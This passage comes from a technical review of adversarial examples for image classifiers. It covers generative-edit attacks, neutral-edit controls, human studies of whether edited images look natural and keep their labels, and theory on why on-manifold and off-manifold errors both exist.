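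| Classifier | Error on unedited ImageNet | Error with the simplest ablation's edits | Error with the full search's edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 16.2% | 25.7% | 34.6% |
| Swin | 16.5% | 27.2% | 36.9% |
| DeiT | 18.0% | 27.6% | 38.0% |
| Vision Mamba | 19.5% | 29.1% | 40.8% |
| MambaVision | 15.8% | 25.2% | 32.1% |

On average, these five networks misclassify 17% of unedited photographs and 37% of edited ones, so nearly half of the error may not come from the edits. The comparison is approximate because the first column covers all 1,000 classes and assumes the base-sized ConvNeXt. An increase of about 20 percentage points is still large for instructions that nobody adapted to the new photographs.

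The comparison with the ablation has a different problem. If a method found no successful instruction for a class, all 50 photographs of that class count as correct. If reused instructions always caused 45% error, a method that found one for 95% of the classes would have a 43% error rate, and a method that found one for 65% would have a 29% error rate, even though their instructions were equally reusable. The ablation succeeded less often in the original attack, so part of the gap probably comes from missing instructions. Comparing error rates on only the classes that both methods cover would show whether it does.

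### What does a neutral edit do?

The remaining 20 points combine the effect of the fog or the beach with the effect of passing the photograph through FLUX.2. Measuring the error on photographs that FLUX.2 was instructed to reproduce unchanged could separate the two, but Song, Go and Jung report no such control.

Earlier studies did include a control for the effect of the editing process itself. In *LANCE*, Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) used one model to caption a photograph and a language model to change one part of the caption, such as the background. Stable Diffusion then edited the photograph to match. When they reconstructed the photographs with their captions unchanged, the accuracy of four classifiers changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. *ImageNet-E* (2023), a set of edited animal photographs, has a similar control, which adds noise to the background and then removes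 it. This lowered the accuracy of ordinarily trained classifiers by between 0.7 and 2.1 points.

These results suggest a small effect, but both methods were built to stay close to the original. Prabhu and colleagues tuned the inversion of each photograph until it reproduced the original, and *ImageNet-E* pasted the original animal back into the picture. Newer editors that follow instructions can change more than the user requested. According to *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (2026), FLUX.2-dev, which is related to the editor in the attack, sometimes generated a new scene when asked to "make it snowy winter". *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a check for such side effects, which requires enough change inside the region the instruction concerns and very little outside it.

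Even a neutral edit could raise or lower the error. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) found that ResNet-50 recognised only 68% of plain Stable Diffusion images of 100 ImageNet classes, and 74% after the generator was adapted to ImageNet. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) found that generated images could be much easier than photographs. Its ResNet-50 failed on 8% of ImageNet's test photographs of flies but only 0.48% of generated ones, perhaps because the generator draws typical flies.

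The control therefore has to use the same editor as the attack. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) does this by passing its real photographs through the same Gemini image model as its altered ones, with an instruction to preserve the object, background, lighting and camera angle.

### One model as proposer and verifier

Gemma both proposes the changes and checks the results, which is a risk because models can score their own work too highly. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own image captions an average score of 0.80, while GPT-4o gave them 0.69. The attack is only partly comparable, because FLUX.2 makes the images that Gemma checks. But any error in how Gemma defines a class affects both its proposals and its checks. If it accepts school buses of any colour, it may propose green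 paint and then approve the result, although many people would call the repainted vehicle simply a bus.

Using a different model as the verifier would help with such shared mistakes, but it could still accept a bad picture because the search submits many. If a verifier wrongly approves one bad picture in ten, and the search submits five bad ones, the chance that it approves at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Song, Go and Jung also don't describe verifying the 21,500 reused edits, where an instruction written for one photograph may suit another badly.

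The paper's main text reports no human study. It measures image quality with automatic scores, on which the attack does reasonably well, but a sharp, attractive picture can still show the wrong class. The reused instructions are good evidence that some edits make photographs harder for many networks at once. But without a neutral edit for comparison and a check by people, it is unclear how much of that difficulty is a weakness of the networks.

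### Backgrounds, sizes and companions

Song, Go and Jung do not break down their main results by type of edit, so it is hard to tell whether fog, beaches or paint causes the most errors. The earlier studies are more informative on this.

Prabhu and colleagues worked with 15 ImageNet classes that classifiers often recognise by context. They varied the caption's subject, object, background, an adjective or the kind of picture (photograph, painting, sculpture). Changing the background affected the classifiers' confidence most, followed by changing the kind of picture. Some failures involved things that usually appear with the labelled object. ResNet-50 recognised a dog sled behind huskies but not behind schnauzers, possibly because few schnauzers pull sleds in the training photographs. Its confidence in "howler monkey" depended on the colour of the background, and in "seat belt" on the type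 of vehicle, even though the vehicle was barely visible.

Accuracy fell by only 4.2 to 8.0 percentage points across four classifiers. This is far below the success rates of Song, Go and Jung, mainly because Prabhu and colleagues did not use the classifier to select the edits. They measured how much a typical edit lowers accuracy, while an attack searches many edits for the most harmful one. Fifteen people checked 50 of the pictures and found the original label still plausible for 95%, so edits that made the label wrong could account for a good part of even this small drop. One such edit turned a typewriter into a stapler in a picture labelled "space bar".

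In *ImageNet-E*, making the background more complex lowered accuracy by 9.2 points on average. Shrinking the animal to 5% of the picture lowered it by 18.3 points, so size can matter more than scenery. ResNet-50 lost 13 points with the more complex backgrounds and 30 with backgrounds made using adversarial guidance. Some of that extra loss may come from the kind of faint noise that Collins and colleagues found in guided diffusion images, rather than from the scenery.

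The amount of a change matters too. Dünkel and colleagues trained small add-ons to a diffusion model that gradually add one of 14 changes, such as snow, fog or rain. They recorded each classifier's failure point, the smallest amount of change at which it gets an image wrong. The ranking of more than 40 classifiers changed with the type and severity of the shift, so an instruction such as "in snow" omits an important detail, how much snow to add. They also found that state-space models, which process an image as a sequence with a running memory, were more robust than other designs. The attack results support this only partly. MambaVision, which combines state-space layers with attention, was the hardest network to fool, but Vision Mamba was easier to fool than ConvNeXt, Swin or DeiT.

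### Rare combinations

Some failures appear only when several changes coincide. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, searched for such failures by filling in a prompt template for minivans with a viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background. Of the 18,720 possible prompts, they tested 1,230, chosen so that every combination of values for any three properties appeared at least once. For each prompt, they generated 16 images with Stable Diffusion and took the classifier's median confidence, so that a few badly drawn minivans would not skew the result.

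When the prompt was neutral, the classifiers recognised the minivans with high confidence. When it was "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest", VGG16, an older network, labelled 25% of the images as snowploughs. A vision transformer made the same mistake on 300 of 1,000 images, though changing only one property did not mislead it. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowploughs are orange and appear in snowy forests more often than minivans, and that a rear view would hide a plough, so the classifier can't rule out a snowplough because no plough is visible.

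ConvNeXt labelled only 1% of the same images as snowploughs, which suggests that most of them did show minivans. Metzen and colleagues also found 16 real photographs that matched the prompt, and ConvNeXt called six of them snowploughs. Sixteen photographs are too few for a reliable rate, but the gap between 1% and six in 16 is a reason not to treat the rates on generated images as predictions for real photographs. The rates also don't measure how often people photograph an orange minivan in a snowy forest.

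The method also revealed a more harmful error: one classifier labelled up to 25% of the generated images of certain groups of people, including old African men with long hair, as "ape". To check the search, Metzen and colleagues planted known errors in a car classifier, such as a failure on one combination of colour, background and type of car, and the search found them with high accuracy. However, if most images for a prompt fail to show the intended object, the median no longer helps, and the search reports an error that the classifier did not make.

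### Starting from the failures

Wiles and colleagues found the properties by examining a classifier's errors rather than choosing them in advance. They generated images of a class from a plain prompt, collected the ones that ResNet-50 misclassified, and had a captioning model describe them. Then they generated new images from each description to see whether the error became more common.

| Class and added description | Error, plain prompt | Error, with description | Typical confusion |
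|---|---|---|---|
| Fly, "it is on a flower" | 0.48% | 4.11% | Bee |
| Crayfish, "it is in a net" | 0.93% | 6.31% | Chain-link fence |
| Persian cat, "the background is green" | 0.11% | 0.64% | Wild cats, such as lynx |

The plain prompt is a neutral control, which the reuse test lacks. The relative increases are large. For example, confusing a crayfish with a fence became about 3,700 times as common. Still, the classifier correctly classified about 96% of the flies on flowers. Even for unambiguous prompts, the generator drew the wrong object in about 1.45% of images, so the smallest rates in the table deserve some caution.

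The descriptions also led to classifier errors on images from other sources. With DALL·E 2, another image generator, adding the flower raised the number of flies labelled as bees from none to nine out of 30. In photographs from Google Image Search, that number rose from none to two out of 30, and the number of crayfish labelled as fences rose from none to four.

In a larger run, Wiles and colleagues collected 12,332 generated images that ResNet-50 misclassified. A second ResNet-50, trained from a different random start, misclassified 78% of them. Networks first trained on a larger dataset still misclassified 39% to 53%. These results support the idea that the networks share weaknesses, although generated images that showed the wrong object could also cause shared errors.

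Their search can miss failures that are easy to describe. For the Persian cat, it settled on the green background. When Wiles and colleagues put the cat in snow instead, the error rate rose to 8.15%, and the classifier mistook it for a snow leopard five times as often as against the green background.

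## Do people find the examples natural, and do they keep their label?

If an attacker uses a generator to make a 1 but it produces a 7, and the classifier labels the image "7", the classifier is right. The attack still counts as a success because that label differs from the intended one. Without a norm bound, this error can't be ruled out by copying the label of a nearby image, so a person has to check the results.

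Images that don't show their intended label are more common among successful attacks than among the generator's ordinary outputs, because a search keeps only images for which the classifier's output differs from that label. Suppose a generator draws the wrong digit in 1% of its images, and a classifier misclassifies 1% of the correctly drawn ones. Out of 10,000 images, the generator gets 100 wrong, and the classifier misclassifies 99 of the other 9,900. If the classifier correctly identifies the digits in the 100 wrong images, the search returns 199 apparent errors, about half of which are the generator's mistakes. With a classifier that misclassifies only 0.2%, the generator's share rises to 83%, so checking the labels matters most for the most accurate classifiers.

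In an appendix to their 2018 paper, Song and colleagues argue that when the classifier contradicts the intended label, the classifier is more likely to be wrong than the label. They admit that this argument needs fairly strong assumptions about the generator, and they also paid people to check.

A human study can test label preservation, plausibility or imperceptibility, and an image may pass one test and fail another.

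An image can keep its label without being plausible, as a blue dog does, or be plausible but have the wrong label, as when a generator that should have drawn a 1 draws a neat 7. A summer photograph edited into a winter scene may be plausible and keep its label, yet still look edited to someone looking for edits.

### Early studies

Zhao and colleagues ran a small pilot study on plausibility. They picked 20 MNIST digits, generated two examples from each, one against the random forest and one against LeNet, and collected 13 responses to each question. Respondents thought 88% of the random-forest examples and 71% of the LeNet examples looked handwritten. Asked which of the two was closer to the original digit, they picked the random-forest example 87% of the time. They also judged the changes more natural than those of the fast gradient sign method in 78% of comparisons.

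A similar pilot with 20 pairs of sentences had only four responses per question. Respondents found 86% of the sentences generated against the LSTM grammatical and 81% similar to the original. For the more accurate TreeLSTM, the figures were 78% and 58%. In both pilots, the examples generated against the more accurate classifier were less natural, probably because the search had to move further from the original to fool it.

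Zhao and colleagues didn't ask respondents which digit an image showed, so the pilot doesn't measure whether the examples keep their label. They say they assume that small latent changes preserve it. They also give no score for real MNIST digits, so it is hard to judge how bad 71% is.

Song and colleagues did measure label preservation, and on a much larger scale. They generated 1,000 images of each digit against each of two certified defences. A majority of raters confirmed the intended digit for 86.6% of the images made against one defence and 88.8% against the other. In a related experiment, raters confirmed the intended label for 84.2% of generated house numbers and 91.1% of generated faces.

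The averages combine very different results for different digits. Raters confirmed over 96% of the 8s but only 48.3% and 57.3% of the 1s. About half of the apparent errors on the digit 1 were therefore not errors, or involved images that people could not read. A 1 is little more than one stroke, so there may be few ways to make a classifier misread it without adding part of another digit. An attack's overall success rate can thus be roughly right even when most of its results for one class are wrong.

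Song and colleagues also tested imperceptibility by showing people an adversarial image next to a random real digit and asking which one was synthetic. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For comparison, they ran PGD with ε values (0.31 and 0.2) large enough to fool the two defences about as often as their own attack did.

| Defence under attack | Raters spotted the generated image | Raters spotted the PGD image |
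|---|---|---|
| First certified defence | 76.8% | 92.9% |
| Second certified defence | 78.2% | 87.6% |

Some of these correct answers are lucky guesses. If people either see the difference or guess, a score of 76.8% means that they spotted the generated digit in about 54% of pairs, since 54% plus half of the remaining 46% is 77%. By the same calculation, they spotted the heavy noise in about 86% of the PGD pairs against that defence. People may have spotted the generated digits partly because of the generator's usual faults, rather than anything the attack added.

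### A larger study of imperceptibility

Fazlija and colleagues designed SCOOTER because earlier researchers had often called their images imperceptible without adequate evidence. They tested six attacks, each in a separate online experiment, with 346 participants in total. Three attacks change colours. SemAdv shifts the whole picture's hue and saturation, cAdv recolours selected regions, and NCF (Natural Color Fool) recolours regions using colours typical of real scenes. The other three are diffusion attacks: DiffAttack, ACA and the probabilistic method of Zhang and colleagues, which Fazlija and colleagues call AdvPP.

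Each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 successful adversarial images, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The program chose both sets at random, so a participant might not see the original of an altered picture. Six more items tested attention. Participants first had to pass a colour-vision test, because several attacks change colours, and then pick out the edited picture in at least five of six practice pairs. After these checks, 74 of the 128 people invited to the first experiment remained.

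### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A non-significant difference between two averages does not show that they are equal, because the study may be too small to detect a difference. Suppose an attack's images really score 0.5 points below real photographs, and a small study estimates this gap with a standard error of 0.4. The gap is only 1.25 standard errors, so it is not statistically significant, and a careless researcher could report that people can't tell the images from real photographs. This error is more likely in smaller studies because their standard errors are larger.

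An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the gap is too large, and requires evidence against it. Let Δ be the mean rating of real photographs minus the mean rating of altered ones. With a margin of 0.2, the procedure tests two hypotheses:

- Δ is below −0.2, meaning that the altered images look clearly more real than the photographs.
- Δ is above +0.2, meaning that the photographs look clearly more real.

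An attack passes only if both hypotheses are rejected at the 5% level, which is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for Δ to lie between −0.2 and +0.2. In the example above, the interval runs from −0.16 to 1.16, so the attack fails. A gap of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.04 gives an interval from 0.03 to 0.17 and passes, even though the difference would be significant in an ordinary test. Fazlija and colleagues calculate Δ with a statistical model that allows for strict and lenient raters and for photographs that look odd to begin with.

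They based the margin on how much ratings of real photographs vary between groups of people. From each of the first three experiments, they drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants. In the experiment with the widest spread, the mean rating of real photographs was 0.921 overall and ranged from 0.748 to 1.114 across the groups, roughly 0.2 in either direction. This spread measures noise in the study, not the smallest difference that would matter to a viewer. The margin would have to be more than five times as wide for any of the six attacks to pass.

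### All six attacks fail

| Attack | Mean rating, altered images | Mean rating, real photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| SemAdv | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| ACA | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |

Fazlija and colleagues expected more sophisticated attacks to look more convincing, and the diffusion attacks did better overall. But SemAdv, the simplest of the six, had a smaller gap than DiffAttack, whose designers had described its changes as almost indistinguishable.

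The faults differed by attack. NCF often gave the whole picture strong, unrealistic colours. DiffAttack made textures too smooth and damaged any writing in the picture. AdvPP sharpened edges and deformed objects in the background. ACA produced essentially new pictures, with the main object drawn abstractly and little detail behind it.

Participants who saw AdvPP or ACA images also trusted the real photographs less, and took about 23 minutes on average instead of 18 or 19. Convincing fakes seem to make people doubt real images. The gap between the ratings of real and altered images is therefore a better measure than the rating of the altered images alone, which would put SemAdv ahead of ACA.

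A seventh experiment used an attack that builds its images using several surrogate models and is designed to keep the changes small. Its gap was 1.01, the smallest of all, but it still failed. Only 108 of its 2,966 images fooled the victim model.

### Automatic scores and GPT-4o

A SCOOTER experiment costs about £215, so researchers have a reason to prefer automatic measures. Fazlija and colleagues tested eight of them. For each measure, they ranked the six attacks and gave five points to the best and none to the worst, so the highest possible total was 40. They also gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, much the same instructions as they gave the participants, which cost at most $5 per attack.

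| Attack, from most to least obvious to people | Combined automatic score | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Altered images that GPT-4o rated as modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 31 | 147 | 95% |
| cAdv | 19 | 548 | 90% |
| DiffAttack | 21 | 696 | 89% |
| SemAdv | 21 | 1,329 | 89% |
| ACA | 11 | 793 | 61% |
| AdvPP | 17 | 1,865 | 29% |

NCF was the attack people spotted most easily, but it got the best automatic score by a wide margin, and the two attacks they found hardest to spot got the worst scores. The Fréchet distance between the altered images and the real photographs was especially misleading.

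Differences in the number of images may explain part of this reversal. The Fréchet distance tends to be larger when one collection is small, and the study included only images that had fooled the classifier. That left about 2,700 images for NCF, 420 for SemAdv and 240 for AdvPP, and the attacks with the fewest images have the largest distances. Repeating the comparison with an equal number of images per attack would show how much of the reversal remains.

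Comparing scores one image at a time avoids this problem, but the scores still matched human ratings poorly. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 measures that compare an altered picture with its original. TOPIQ, the best overall, had a rank correlation of 0.46 (1 would be perfect agreement) with human ratings for SemAdv. For the other five attacks, its correlation was below 0.3, and for cAdv it was slightly negative. One reason may be that these measures use the original picture, which the participants usually did not see. The size of a change does not determine how natural the altered picture looks.

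Song, Go and Jung report image-quality and similarity scores for their scenario attack and earlier ones, but good scores of this kind are weak evidence that people would find the scenario attack's pictures natural. On five measures that judge an image's quality without an original, DiffAttack came first three times and ACA twice, yet people in SCOOTER rated both attacks' images, on average, as probably modified. On a measure of similarity to the original, NCF scored about 0.95 and ACA just over 0.5, yet people found NCF's changes much easier to spot than ACA's. The comparison is loose because the two papers used different photographs and victim models.

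GPT-4o's ratings agreed with people's better than most of the automatic measures did. It rated 96% of the real photographs as real and detected about nine in ten images from four of the attacks. But it missed most AdvPP images, giving them an average rating of +0.50 where people gave −0.52. It can cheaply screen out obvious attacks, but a high rating from it is weak evidence that people would find an image natural. A newer model might do better, and researchers could test this against the published human ratings.

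### Is the test too strict?

Imperceptibility is a stricter requirement than plausibility. SCOOTER's recruitment notice asked people how good they were at detecting modified images, and the instructions told them to rate greyscale pictures as modified, even though a greyscale photograph is plausible and keeps its label. Someone scrolling past a picture, with no reason to suspect it, would probably notice much less. Failing SCOOTER therefore refutes the claim in the DiffAttack paper's title that people can't see the changes, but not the weaker claim of Zhao and colleagues that their digits look like something a person would write.

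The choice of victim model and photographs also made the test harder for the attacks. Fazlija and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained to resist norm-bounded perturbations of up to 4/255, and photographs that it classified correctly with high confidence. An attack has to change such photographs more to make the network misclassify them. The changes made by NCF and cAdv looked stronger in SCOOTER than in the papers that introduced those attacks. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that this could be because the network was robust or because the examples in those papers were chosen to look good.

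Fazlija and colleagues also tested whether their findings depend on this network by running the finished images through four ordinary classifiers. How real an image looked to people barely correlated with how many of the four it fooled (rank correlations between −0.16 and 0.08). They conclude that the effect is not specific to the victim model. But every one of these images was made against the robust network. An attack on an ordinary network might have stopped sooner, with a smaller change, and the correlations can't show how that image would have looked. Repeating the study with images made against an ordinary ResNet-50 would show whether the findings depend on the robust network.

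An attack is also scored on the average over its images in this test, but an attacker may need only one image that looks real. An attack that fails the test may well have produced some images that look real to most people.

SCOOTER did not ask participants what the images showed, so its results don't measure how many images kept their label. When the aim is to find a classifier's mistakes, whether an image kept its label matters more than whether people can see that it was edited.

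### Invalid inputs in software testing

Software engineers use similar searches to test image classifiers and have measured this directly. A test image is valid if a person can confidently give it one of the classifier's labels, and it is useful only if that label is also still the intended one. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked 220 people to judge images from five test generators. The searches started from an image of a 5 for handwritten digits and house numbers, and from an image of a pizza for ImageNet. The researchers had two people judge each image and dropped it if the two disagreed about its validity.

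In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of images that people found valid. The second is the share of those valid images that kept their label.

| Test generator | What it changes | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet pizzas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | Pixels, with faint noise | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| DeepXplore | Pixels, with patches and lighting | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
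| DeepJanus | A line drawing of the digit | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | Not tested |
| Sinvad | The latent vector | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | Values inside the generator | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |

On handwritten digits, almost all the images from the two methods that use a generative model were valid, but over 40% of them no longer showed a 5. Sinvad's house numbers lost their label most often. The two judges agreed on the validity of 74 of the 100 images and accepted 67 as house numbers, but only about six of these still showed a 5. The rest were convincing pictures of other digits, so the classifier may have labelled many of them correctly.

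House numbers are hard to read even before they are perturbed, because the pictures are small and often include part of a neighbouring digit. DLFuzz adds only faint noise, but just half of its valid images kept their label. Copying the original label therefore seems unreliable on this dataset even for small perturbations, though Sinvad did far worse, keeping the label on only 9%. The ImageNet results come from only 20 pictures per method, all of pizza, so Feature Perturbations' perfect score may not extend to other classes.

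Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validators. Each uses a network trained to compress and rebuild images from the classifier's training set, and rejects an image if the network rebuilds it badly. The validators matched people's judgments of validity 78% of the time. Many of the disagreements over digits involved DeepXplore images with a grey background, which people could read but the validators rejected as too unlike the training images. On ImageNet, the validators accepted every image, including several from Sinvad that people saw as a meaningless mixture of parts.

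Even a perfect validator of this kind would not detect when an image's label has changed. Both validators accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers, because a clear 1 resembles the training data as much as a clear 5 does.

### Do better generators help?

In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) compared a GAN, a diffusion model and a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses images into latent vectors and learns to rebuild them. The same genetic algorithm changed each generator's latent vectors until the classifier's label changed, and 364 people judged the resulting images. With the larger of two step sizes, at least 97% of the searches in every task ended in an apparent error.

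The table shows how many of these apparent errors people confirmed, meaning both judges found the image valid and its label unchanged.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 (36%) | 42 of 96 (44%) | 12 of 87 (14%) |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 (12%) | 15 of 83 (18%) | 4 of 95 (4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 (10%) | 5 of 69 (7%) | 37 of 87 (43%) |
| ImageNet, teddy bears | 9 of 14 (64%) | 23 of 85 (27%) | 46 of 87 (53%) |
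| ImageNet, pizzas | 15 of 25 (60%) | 44 of 99 (44%) | 63 of 73 (86%) |

These percentages are conservative, since an image on which the judges disagreed counts as unconfirmed. Even so, a success rate close to 100% can fall to 4% once people check the images. The diffusion model did well on photographs and badly on digits, perhaps because it was trained mainly on colour pictures. Its results also varied by class, from 53% for teddy bears to 86% for pizzas. The search used a guidance strength of only 1.4, compared with Stable Diffusion's usual 7.5, which gave the prompt less control over the class. Stronger guidance might have preserved more labels.

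Keeping the search closer to typical images also helps preserve labels. Merabishvili and colleagues had two people check images made with different amounts of truncation. Without truncation (a setting of 1.0), they accepted 11 of 25 generated MNIST digits, or 44%. At 0.6, they accepted 80%. On the clothing images, acceptance peaked at 0.5. Truncation acts as a kind of bound in latent space, so it can recover some of the label preservation lost by dropping the norm bound. But it also keeps the search from reaching unusual images, where a classifier may have other weaknesses.

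The wording of the question probably affects these numbers. Merabishvili and colleagues asked people whether each image was a valid example of the intended class, while Maryam and colleagues had people choose from a list of classes. A person who sees an ambiguous digit may agree that it is a valid 5 but choose 3 from a list, so a yes-or-no question may give higher rates of agreement with the intended label.

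Neither format shows how unsure people were. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) lets raters answer "unsure" and reports the share of these answers as an ambiguity score, alongside label preservation and realism. It also reports how much the raters agreed, which a majority vote does not show.

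## Why do both kinds of example exist?

The same classifier can misclassify real data and also react to changes that never occur in real data, and correcting one fault may not correct the other. An example with only two input numbers illustrates this.

### Two faults in one classifier

Each input is a pair of numbers, (z, u). In real data u is always 0, so the data manifold is the line of points (z, 0). The correct label is "positive" when z > −3, but the classifier outputs "positive" when z + 7u > 0.

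The input (2, 0) has a score of 2, so the classifier correctly labels it positive. The shortest change that brings the score to zero is (−0.04, −0.28), with a length of 2/√50, or about 0.28. The new input, (1.96, −0.28), has a score of 1.96 − 7 × 0.28 = 0. Any further step in that direction makes the classifier output "negative". Nearly all of this change is in u, which does not vary in real data. An attacker who must stay on the line can change only z, so they have to move the input by 2, about seven times as far.

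Beyond that point the classifier makes errors on real data. At (−1, 0) the score is −1 and the classifier outputs "negative", but the correct label is positive. It makes the same error on every real input with z between −3 and 0. Below −3 the correct label becomes negative, so the classifier is right again.

Suppose an engineer removes the weight on u, so that the classifier outputs "positive" when z > 0. The smallest change that fools it at (2, 0) rises from 0.28 to 2, but the classifier still misclassifies every real input with z between −3 and 0. If the engineer instead keeps the weight and corrects the threshold, so that the rule is z + 3 + 7u > 0, all the errors on real data disappear. The score at (2, 0) is now 5, so a change of length 5/√50, or about 0.71, still fools the classifier.

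An adversarial example is *on-manifold* if it lies where real data lie, like (−1, 0), and *off-manifold* if it lies elsewhere, like an input just past (1.96, −0.28). Norm-bounded perturbations usually produce off-manifold examples, while searching a generator's outputs is meant to find on-manifold ones.

### Why the weight on u survives training

Training changes each weight according to the gradient of the loss, and the gradient for the weight on u is proportional to u. Because u is always zero for real data, the weight keeps its initial value.

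Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. Their data lie in a flat subspace that leaves ℓ of the d input dimensions unused. If k of the m hidden neurons are active for an input, then with high probability the part of the output's gradient that points in unused directions has a length of at least

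√(kℓ / 2md)

With half the neurons active and half the dimensions unused, this is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2), or about 0.35, regardless of the number of dimensions. A typical input gets longer as the number of dimensions grows, so the change needed to fool the network becomes small relative to the input. Melamed and colleagues also proved that one small perturbation in the unused directions can fool the network on many inputs.

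That second theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) · log(m²d). In MNIST, 153 directions account for 95% of the variation among images, which leaves 631 of the 784 dimensions nearly unused. Even if those 631 were completely unused, the condition would hold only for networks with at most three hidden neurons. The gradient result has no such restriction, and the paper's experiments suggest the effect may extend to deeper networks.

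The theory implies two remedies, starting with smaller weights or penalising large weights during training. In the two-number example, a penalty would steadily shrink the weight of 7, because that weight doesn't affect the output for any real input, but the penalty would not move the threshold from 0 to −3.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, reached a similar conclusion for the same type of network. They proved that having more input dimensions than the data occupy makes the network easier to fool with off-manifold changes but does not affect its accuracy on new real data.

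### Tests on letters, digits, clothes and faces

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, looked for the two faults in image classifiers. They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Images | Training and test images | Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| FONTS | Letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces | 960,000 and 40,000 | Known exactly |
| EMNIST | Handwritten digits | 240,000 and 40,000 | Approximated by generators |
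| Fashion-MNIST | Clothing | 60,000 and 10,000 | Approximated by generators |
| CelebA | Faces, labelled male or female | 182,000 and 20,000 | Approximated by generators |

The researchers created the FONTS dataset for this study. A program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter at random, so they know every setting that produced an image. For the other datasets, they trained a separate generator for each class.

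They trained small convolutional networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks for each amount of data. They attacked each network with PGD at ε = 0.3, and also with a version of PGD that changes the latent vector:

maximise L(f(G(z + ζ)), y) over ζ, subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η

Here z is the latent vector of the test image, ζ is the change to it, G is the generator and y is the correct label. Each latent number can change by at most η = 0.3. On FONTS the latent numbers are the program's settings, so the attack might rotate a letter or make it narrower. The attack follows the classifier's gradient, while Zhao and colleagues use a random search.

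Stutz and colleagues require the original label to remain the most probable one for the altered image. To ensure this, they rely on class-specific generators rather than human judges, because a generator trained only on 5s should rarely produce a 6.

*The PGD examples left the manifold.* For each PGD example on FONTS, the researchers searched for the closest image that the program could have drawn with the same letter and typeface. It was almost always the original test image, so the perturbation pointed away from the manifold at nearly a right angle. The result was the same on EMNIST, where they used each image's 50 nearest neighbours to approximate the manifold.

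One explanation is that a well-trained network has a loss near zero all along the nearby manifold of real images. Moving along it barely changes the loss, so the gradient points away from the manifold. This holds only where the network already classifies the surrounding real images correctly, since the loss rises towards a misclassified image on the manifold.

The right angle is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly any unrestricted change to an image would leave the manifold at close to a right angle, whether or not it fooled the network. For a fixed letter and typeface, the program can vary an image in only six ways, but the image has 784 pixels. On average, less than 1% of the squared length of random noise would lie along those six directions.

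Adversarial examples also exist on the manifold, but they were much harder to find than PGD examples. In some, the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover was missing. The generators were imperfect, and a few results, such as a misshapen A, were not really on the manifold. Most of the faces were unrealistic.

As the training set grew, test error fell, and so did the success rate of the latent attack, which measures robustness on the manifold. The relationship was clear on FONTS and EMNIST and looser on Fashion-MNIST, where the generated examples were less like real errors. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation, because an on-manifold adversarial example is an ordinary mistake on an image that is not in the test set. The two measures still differ, since test error measures how common mistakes are, while the attack's success rate measures how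 many test images have a mistake nearby.

With more data, networks with ordinary training became more accurate, but PGD fooled them about as often as before. For one simpler type of network, PGD's success rate stayed close to 100% whatever the test error was.

### Adversarial training on the manifold

Stutz and colleagues then used the latent attack for training. For each training image, the method finds the latent change that raises the loss most, generates the resulting image, and updates the network to classify it correctly.

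On FONTS, this greatly improved accuracy on ordinary test images, especially when there were few training images. Most of the benefit remained when a learned generator replaced the exact program. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and mostly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the generator was less accurate.

A variant uses no generator and instead searches over six parameters for shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the training image, on the assumption that these changes keep the image on the manifold. The method restored the benefit on both EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and worked better than applying the same transformations at random.

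The method depends on the labels staying correct. When a single generator covered all the classes, Stutz and colleagues reduced η to 0.1, but some images still turned into other letters or digits. Training on them gave slightly lower accuracy than ordinary training.

### Must a robust classifier be less accurate?

Some researchers had argued that robustness and accuracy conflict. In a theoretical example by Tsipras and colleagues, no classifier can have both. Stutz and colleagues reply that the attacker in that example may change the correct label. Their illustration uses two features. The first matches the label, +1 or −1, 90% of the time. The second follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 3 for positive inputs and −3 for negative ones. If an attacker moves the second feature from 3 to −3, the new value is e¹⁸ (about 66 million) times as likely for a negative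 input as for a positive one, so a classifier that now outputs "negative" is almost certainly right. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that this reply depends on their definition of an adversarial example.

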